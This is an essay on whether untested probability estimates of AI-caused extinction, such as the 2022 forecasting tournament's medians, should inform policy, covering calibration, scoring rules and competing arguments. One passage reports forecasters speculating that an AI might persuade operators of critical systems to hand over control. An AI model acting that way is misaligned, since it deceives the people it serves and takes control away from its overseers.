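# Probability estimates without demonstrated accuracy: their use in policy, and models as aids to disagreement

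## What it means for a probability estimate to be accurate

Researchers, companies and governments sometimes estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked AI experts and superforecasters for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The median expert gave 3%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody has a record of comparable cases that would show which group to believe. Some writers conclude that such estimates have no place in public policy. Others reply that the estimates help show where people disagree and where to act, even if the overall probabilities are wrong. Both sides are arguing about estimates that lack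 demonstrated accuracy, which is evidence that a forecaster or model has been right about comparable events before. Judging their dispute first requires knowing what it means for a probability to be right.

### The 2022 tournament

Both medians come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations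 had helped most, and the organisers paid the winners in cash.

Rose Hadshar writes in the institute's post on the AI results that extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
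| Extinction from nuclear weapons | about 0.5% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in their row's subject, and there were few of them; the 3% is the median of 29 people's estimates. The experts also disagreed widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

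Before any discussion, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. After months of argument, the gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them.

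The choice of participants may also have affected the medians. Reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite the full report as showing that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to existential risk. They also cite its dropout rates, which were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Karger mentions that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and that the most worried experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Such selection could have worked in other directions.

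A more basic doubt is whether people mean the specific numbers they give. In a survey run alongside the tournament, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, which lies between the figures for the two expert groups. The researchers then showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in a later version, several respondents picked whichever number was now the lowest. Some respondents may therefore have meant only "very unlikely" and taken a figure from the examples. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. People used to probabilities would probably change their answers less, but nobody has measured how much less.

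### Where a probability comes from

The most familiar source of a probability estimate is frequency. An insurer who wants the chance that a driver will have an accident counts accidents among similar drivers. Those past cases are the reference class, and the insurer can narrow it by age or type of car. The essay in AI as Normal Technology suggests that two reasonable choices of data might give answers 20% apart, which is close enough for selling insurance. No choice is uniquely correct. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, gave the example of a possible Greek exit from the eurozone, which could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. People have tried the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction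 from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to the two things most in doubt, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

A second source is a model that one has reason to trust. Their example is Sherlock Holmes, who can put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out the man's plan. The best example outside fiction is asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Physics, together with data from nuclear weapons tests, gives the energy needed to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This may be why natural extinction is the one risk in the table on which experts and superforecasters agree. Karger infers from this agreement that the experts do not simply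 inflate every risk. It does not prove the figure right, since both groups may have started from the same published estimates.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, where someone weighs whatever seems relevant and names a number. Most of the tournament's AI figures were produced this way. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales and found little quantitative modelling in them, least of all on how likely powerful AI is to end badly. They argue that judgement is not an independent source of evidence. In their view, it only allows forecasters to give a number without explaining the induction or deduction behind it, so listeners have to rely on a track record instead. This is part of their case for keeping such figures out of policy. But every estimate of a rare catastrophe depends partly on judgement, because a model cannot provide the probability that it is itself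 wrong.

### Calibration, resolution and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she gives a 10% chance to each of several hundred events, for example, about one in ten of them should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event doesn't provide a frequency to compare with the stated probability. Suppose humanity is alive in 2100. The experts' median forecast gave that outcome a 97% chance, and the superforecasters' median gave it 99.62%. Someone who initially found the two figures equally credible should then favor the superforecasters' figure by only 50.7 to 49.3.

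Calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. Take 100 days, 20 of them wet, and three forecasters:

- Anna says 20% every day.
- Ben says 10% on 80 of the days, of which 8 turn out wet, and 60% on the other 20, of which 12 turn out wet.
- Clara sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but says 0% where he says 10% and 100% where he says 60%.

Anna always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, as her forecast. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and he can tell days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. This ability is called resolution. Clara has as much resolution as Ben, but her probabilities are badly calibrated.

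A scoring rule turns such a record into a number. The Brier score of one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Anna scores 0.64 on each wet day and 0.04 on each dry one, an average of 0.16. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Reversing its sign makes lower scores better under both rules.

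| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Clara | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | infinite |

The first two columns determine the third. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency, here over the 80 days and the 20. Resolution is the average squared distance between those observed frequencies and the base rate. The Brier score equals 0.16, the score for stating the base rate, plus calibration error minus resolution. Clara's overconfidence adds as much to her score as her skill at sorting days subtracts. Under the logarithmic rule her penalty is infinite, because she called eight wet days impossible, and even one would have been enough.

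Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. These rules can only be applied once the outcome is known, so for questions that reach beyond 2030 the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar cautions that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do over decades. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting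 other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

The example of Ben and Anna also shows that two people can give different probabilities for the same day and both be calibrated, because one of them has more information. So the difference between 3% and 0.38% does not by itself show that either group made an error. But the difference is harder to explain by information when the groups have spent four months showing each other their arguments.

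### Shown wrong, untested and untestable

An estimate can lack demonstrated accuracy in several senses, which people often confuse. Some estimates have been checked against outcomes and did poorly. Clara's zeros are one example. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four related results in one field are weak evidence about a forecaster's general accuracy, but they do count against those forecasts of AI progress.

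Other estimates could be checked against facts but have not been yet. For example, researchers can test how well people estimate very small probabilities by asking about ordinary causes of death. Karger tried this with Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first put the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. One person's guess proves nothing, but the same exercise with many people and many causes of death would produce a calibration record. Superforecasters have such a record for questions that resolve within about two years, but nobody has checked their accuracy over fifty years.

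Waiting cannot test an estimate of extinction risk, because no one would be left to check it if extinction happened, and survival would do little to show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate. Survivors could check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but only once, and long after the decisions it was meant to inform. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name two obstacles in this field: slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good proxies for distant outcomes. A good proxy would be an earlier, observable event that provides evidence about the later one. Where one exists, it can provide some indirect evidence of a forecaster's accuracy on a question that can't be tested directly.

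An untested probability estimate may still be accurate. How far people can justifiably rely on it remains open, and depends partly on what they use it for.

### What a policymaker might do with the number

Probability estimates can be used to rank risks, which requires only that their order be right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk and argues that risk managers need to know which are most severe. The order stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high, but it can change if people overestimate unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones. The order also depends on the outcome being considered. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons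 to cause extinction.

Cost-benefit analysis requires more accuracy because the analyst multiplies the probability by the harm, so a uniform error does not cancel out. Raising the estimate from 0.38% to 3% makes the expected harm about eight times as large and may justify a far more expensive policy.

A probability estimate can also trigger a rule. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make mitigation mandatory. MIT Sloan reports that the experts in Saeri's study put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more for 2025 to 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, with catastrophe defined to include the potential for more than a million deaths. For a rule like this, accuracy matters most near the 10% threshold. Reporting a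 true 8% as 12% would reverse the decision, even though the error is much smaller than reporting a true 12% as 40%, which would leave the decision unchanged.

People often give a probability to signal that they are worried, and the number then has to mean the same thing to speaker and listener. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 15%, five times the median among the tournament's experts. IDM reported the tournament's result as a chance of extinction "near 3 per cent", but that was only the experts' figure.

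Decisions about where to send money and researchers may depend less on the probability than expected. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of the money and of the researchers' time, despite the gap between their forecasts. Neglect probably explains part of this, because a smaller risk can deserve the next dollar if few people work on it. When superforecasters were asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear risk first.

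Finally, a government can track estimates over time, as central banks track forecasters' expectations of inflation. Karger makes this comparison, citing the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has put such questions to economists since the 1960s. A steady bias does little to distort a trend if the question and the kind of people who answer it stay the same, but so far both have changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Both figures are below the 12% from 2022, but a different panel answered the 2022 question, which did not specify a pace of progress, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

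## The argument that untested estimates should not inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on the probability of extinction from AI. They made their case in July 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main worry was that such figures would persuade governments to restrict the development or release of AI models. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

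1. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they could not reasonably reject.
2. If the justification includes a probability, someone has to support that probability with past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record.
3. Extinction from AI has no reference class and no reliable theory, and no forecaster has a record on comparable events.
4. Estimates of its probability therefore cannot justify costly restrictions on AI.

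They add that the estimates are probably too high, and that people who turn vague fears into exact numbers mislead their listeners.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to estimates of extinction risk as academic work or ask forecasters to stop publishing them, and they think companies may find them helpful. They also largely agree that people can give probabilities to events that happen only once. They object that nobody has provided good support for these particular estimates, though they accept that someone might do so in future.

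Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. Forecasters can build up a record on milestones, and a government that merely prepares for economic disruption has less need to convince every reasonable person. But even an accurate milestone forecast can be useless. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought a government could learn very little from success in those exams, not even whether AI would replace workers.

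### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that bans the open release of AI models takes something away from the people and companies who would have used them, so it has to be able to tell them why. If its reason is a forecast, the forecaster has to explain the forecast. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because listeners can ignore them, unlike a law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would accept an estimate of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years without asking for the evidence, and they want people to treat estimates about AI the same way.

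Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast a law requiring developers to get a licence for certain models with public funding for defences against AI risks. Only the licence has to meet the higher standard, they argue, because it limits people's freedom and the funding doesn't. They also say that the opponents of a proposed AI safety law in California included companies protecting their interests, but also scholars who, in their experience, mostly thought the state was overstepping its authority on the basis of premises the scholars didn't share. This is evidence that some people demand the higher standard of justification, though Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that whether they are right to demand it is a question of political philosophy.

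If governments applied the principle literally, they could do very little. They already regulate many pollutants and food additives whose danger reasonable people dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more flexible standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they ask for a stronger justification the more extraordinary the measure is. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when milder alternatives exist. The same is true if it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm or bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest.

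The conclusion of the 2024 argument is weaker if a mild restriction needs less justification than a severe one, because a poorly supported probability might then be enough to justify the mild one.

Much of the 2026 essay doesn't depend on probabilities. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on access would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, unless governments controlled which models anyone could publish. If they are right, a government should hesitate to impose such limits even if it knew the exact probability of catastrophe.

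### What can support a probability

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends probabilities that don't come from past cases or a formal model. He asks for the chance of heads in three situations. The first coin is fair. The second may be biased, but nobody knows towards which side. The third "coin" is some unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, with half its outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads". The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it, which people can ask about separately.

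Narayanan and Kapoor can agree with all of this. The coin example shows that someone may give an estimate of 3% without claiming to be an authority. But citizens who have to obey a law based on that estimate will ask how much evidence supports it, and it is a poor answer for a government to say that the number doesn't indicate this.

Alexander also argues that some subjective probabilities have earned trust. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, has done well in forecasting contests and prediction markets. If the team gives a 17% chance that Congress will impeach a president, an oil trader will do better in the long run using that figure than a random one. This is a good argument for relying on Samotsvety about impeachment, but it depends on the team's record, one of the three kinds of support that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. For AI, Alexander says only that people should hold their probabilities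 more lightly, and that a lightly held probability is still clearer than a phrase like "a little likely, but not super likely".

His argument is less convincing when he says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He thinks people find this absurd because they know quite a lot about the question. But ignorance does not imply any particular number. Someone could divide the future into extinction from AI, extinction from something else and survival, and give each a third. Someone else could suppose that AI destroys humanity only if four independent layers of protection all fail. Giving each layer an even chance of failing makes the probability of extinction 1/16, or about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model built from such layers and argues that indifference leads to a higher probability than it first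 appears to, because the layers are related. Anyone who names a figure has therefore assumed some way of dividing up the possibilities, and a policymaker would need to know what that assumption is.

Alexander also defends citing an expert's probability in an argument. He thinks citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of an AI catastrophe is like citing climatologists' belief in global warming. In both cases, the listener learns that a knowledgeable person has arguments worth reading. However, climatologists agree about warming, whereas the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about extinction. Bengio's figure is a reason to read his arguments, but a government that adopted it would still have to explain why it chose his estimate over those of other experts.

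### How much evidence there is about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI's lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Even plentiful data can be of little help when the catastrophe is far larger than anything on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the largest death toll in the data is only about a thousand times the smallest, and the extrapolation extends that range by another factor of ten million. A slight downward curve in the pattern would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. A similar count of deaths from AI would include far fewer cases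 and describe only the AI that exists now.

Theory does not supply a reliable probability either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address whether people could control the AI. The forecasters in the tournament instead speculated that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or might look for resources in space and leave humanity alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they doubt that it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

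That leaves the forecaster's record as a reason to trust an estimate. If a skilled election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think success on other questions is similarly weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction from AI. They also use a thought experiment about two forecasters to argue that we could hardly tell from a forecaster's record whether he or she exaggerates the probability of rare events.

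In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replies that governments already face important risks without a clear reference class, such as nuclear escalation. She cites the analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting a modern American election from only the results before 1804, when the electoral system changed. Acton still thinks people should try, partly because it makes them ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

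Hickman also doubts that the quality of the evidence should determine how governments divide their resources. Astronomers can defend their estimate for asteroids much better than anyone can defend one for AI. A government that acted only on defensible probabilities would therefore spend money on the risks easiest to measure, even if others were much larger. Her reply shows that leaving poorly measured risks out of the budget is also a decision about them, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

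Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment. Forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists, who were often worried about AI before they made any forecasts. The medians published in 2022 may also pull later answers towards them. titotal adds that people can overestimate a risk because they are trying to be modest. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower number would sound overconfident. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about one in 14,000.

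These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they don't show what the right figure is. titotal also lists errors that would push estimates down, such as expecting the future to resemble the present and avoiding frightening information. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on it whether or not the arguments are good, so selection alone doesn't show that their estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive and do not discuss them. Without knowing how large the opposing errors are, nobody can be sure how far to adjust the experts' 3%, or even in which direction.

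### Vague fears and exact numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of how numbers can mislead is the 15% chance of extinction that Lina Khan gave as an optimist. The figure bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers, who mostly lack training with very small probabilities, then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer plain words, and they admire the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk for being blunt, although they disagree with it.

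But Khan's number also prevented a misunderstanding, because it revealed that she and her listeners meant different things by "optimistic". If she had said only that she was optimistic, they would have assumed she meant the same thing they did.

Hickman makes this point more generally. She cites a study in which Richards Heuer, an expert on intelligence analysis, asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly unlikely" meant, and got widely varying answers. She argues that Narayanan and Kapoor make estimates of their own when they use words like "negligible". This example is unfair, because they wrote that policies should be helpful "even if the risk is negligible", without claiming that it is. Her criticism applies better to their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, and to their comment on Khan, since a thousandth of 15% is 0.015%.

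Hickman also thinks that probabilities reveal disagreements when people say how they would change them. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, while the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the sceptic's estimate of extinction would rise to one in a thousand, but the worried person's would rise only to 10.2%, because the worried person expected something of the kind.

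The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. After the attack, a consistent sceptic could put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 at most. Hickman's slip illustrates the advantage of using numbers, because no one could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" afterwards. But being consistent would not make either person's estimate accurate.

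The other advantage Hickman claims is that people can follow an estimate over time. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During the same weeks, newspaper commentary alternated between warnings and reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that repeating the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers, and Hickman replies that this is the purpose of repeating it.

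Her example favours her case because it is a single question, chosen after the fact, about an event for which new evidence arrived every few days. With AI, long periods may pass without any evidence that changes minds.

### The confidence behind a probability

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser draw a distinction that helps describe what Narayanan and Kapoor have established. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) separates the probability that a statement is true from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that probability. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful polling shows an even race, or because she has never looked at the race. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts, which can differ from one another.

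| Part of confidence | What it asks | Estimates of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | How much does the estimate depend on what the analyst believed beforehand? | Narayanan and Kapoor consider it poor |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart are the estimates that a reasonable person could hold? | Very far apart |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much would further study change the estimate? | Four months of argument changed the 2022 estimates only modestly |

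Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this paper, and say that estimates of AI risk rest on weak evidence and that opinions about the risk vary widely. The tournament's results support the second claim. They don't discuss responsiveness, although it affects whether a government should act now or wait.

Low confidence doesn't remove a probability from a cost-benefit calculation. In standard decision theory, a badly supported 3% has the same weight as a well-supported one. An official who gave equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could use the average, 1.69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in an earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single figure in this way. So although Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that the estimates are poor, they still need their premise about justification to conclude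 that a government should ignore them.

One reason evidence matters, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, is that many people believe a government should not harm anyone without concrete grounds. On this view, a jury should not convict a defendant just because people like him are often guilty, even if that makes his guilt likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the same reasoning in a decision about war. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this conclusion because his analysts could not find the rest of the programme. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

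In the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Analysts had better evidence about al-Kibar and agreed about it more. But by the spring of 2011 they had run out of practical ways to learn who was in the compound, and the occupants might leave at any time, so President Obama ordered the raid. The reactor at al-Kibar was years from producing material for a weapon, and analysts could keep studying it. The two presidents decided differently partly because waiting was useful only at al-Kibar. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise applies most directly to decisions that restrict Americans' freedom, which neither of these did.

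Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials notice these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington three fictional decisions, including whether to launch a raid to rescue hostages. They varied the probability that the hostages were in the building, the quality of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the likelihood that more study would change their view. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether decision makers should gather more information before choosing.

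| | More study could change the assessment | More study would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more study was likely to help, disagreement among the analysts made no clear difference to whether participants wanted to wait. When more study was unlikely to help, participants still wanted to wait if the analysts disagreed. Estimates of AI risk may fit this second case, since the forecasters disagree and further discussion has done little to change that. The experiment suggests that officials would hesitate to act on such estimates, but it doesn't show that they would be right to, because waiting has drawbacks and no benefit if more study won't help.

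Whether waiting would help with AI depends on what governments do in the meantime. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments fund research on risks and monitor how people use AI and how it fails. This makes sense only if new facts can change the estimates more than argument has. But they opened their 2024 essay by acknowledging that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

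### Which policies a probability assumes

Even a well-supported probability of extinction might not be enough for a government to decide what to do. In a comment on the essay "AI as Normal Technology", a reader, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that the figure reflects both the danger and people's efforts to prevent it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. AI has no such clear baseline. If people did nothing, there would be no AI and no risk, but if companies build AI, they will try to make it controllable because customers want products that do what they ask.

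For example, Ada might think the chance of extinction is 11% without new safety laws and 1% with them, and that there is an 80% chance governments will pass the laws. Her overall estimate would be 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1%, which is 3%. Bill might think the chance is 3% whether or not the laws pass. Both would answer 3% in a survey, but the laws are extremely valuable if Ada is right and useless if Bill is.

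Sharpe went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach to existential risk from AI is useless. A survey could ask Ada and Bill for one probability with the laws and another without. The study by Saeri and colleagues asked about a world without new measures, so readers at least know what its estimates assume. Such conditional estimates would still have no demonstrated accuracy, and forecasters would also have to judge what the laws would achieve.

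### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor ended their 2024 essay by saying that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they called unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander objected in the comments that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. He asked how they could know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. He also asked whether a good policy, if it has to help even when the risk is negligible, should also have to help when the risk is high.

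They explain the first claim in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If a few companies controlled the most capable models, many applications would share the same weaknesses, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Safety researchers outside those companies would lack the access they need. Governments that relied on keeping models secret would also be unprepared if one leaked. These are plausible ways for restrictions to do harm, but they are the same kind of evidence as the stories about how AI might escape human control, since nobody has measured either.

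The same essay describes the effects of AI policies as uncertain in direction as well as size. It also acknowledges that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were built. It recommends pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This position is close to what Englander asked for, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

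Their argument about the burden of proof does not depend on that statement. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, they say that people who cite high estimates are asking the state to limit freedom and so have to defend those estimates. Opponents of a restriction would then only have to show that its supporters have failed to justify it, not that the restriction is dangerous.

However, people who might die in a catastrophe could also ask for a justification. A government that lets a company build something that may kill them relies on the belief that the risk is acceptably low, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Governments sometimes place the burden of justification on whoever wants permission, as when a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the burden on whoever wants a restriction, as liberal states do with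 speech and publication. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle which approach to use, because the choice requires a judgement about how to weigh freedom against protection from other people's risks.

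## Whether skill at forecasting rare events can be measured

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record could be good enough to justify an unexplained estimate of the chance of a very rare event. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor say the first forecaster may be slightly better at everyday questions and still overestimate the chances of rare events by orders of magnitude. They use a thought experiment to argue that no scoring rule penalises this error enough for anyone to notice it.

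### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer a large set of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks from a forecaster's record.

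The numbers are so large because G's error is small and affects few questions. G's floor, e, is 0.01 here. When the true probability p is below e, saying e instead of p adds (e − p)² to the expected Brier penalty. This averages e²/3 as p runs from 0 to e. Only a fraction e of the questions lie in that range, so the average gap over all questions is e³/3, or about 1/3,000,000. Under the logarithmic rule, the extra penalty is p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)). This averages about e/4 over the same range, so the average gap over all questions is about e²/4, or 1/40,000.

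Random variation in scores easily hides gaps of this size. When F correctly gives an event a 90% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under both rules. The typical error in an average of N scores is then √(0.1/N), which must be much smaller than the gap for the gap to be detected. Leaving out constants, N must be about 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score. If e is 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

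The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on F and G answering different questions. Most of the noise comes from which questions each happened to get and how those turned out, which is unrelated to G's floor. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so those questions add no noise to the comparison.

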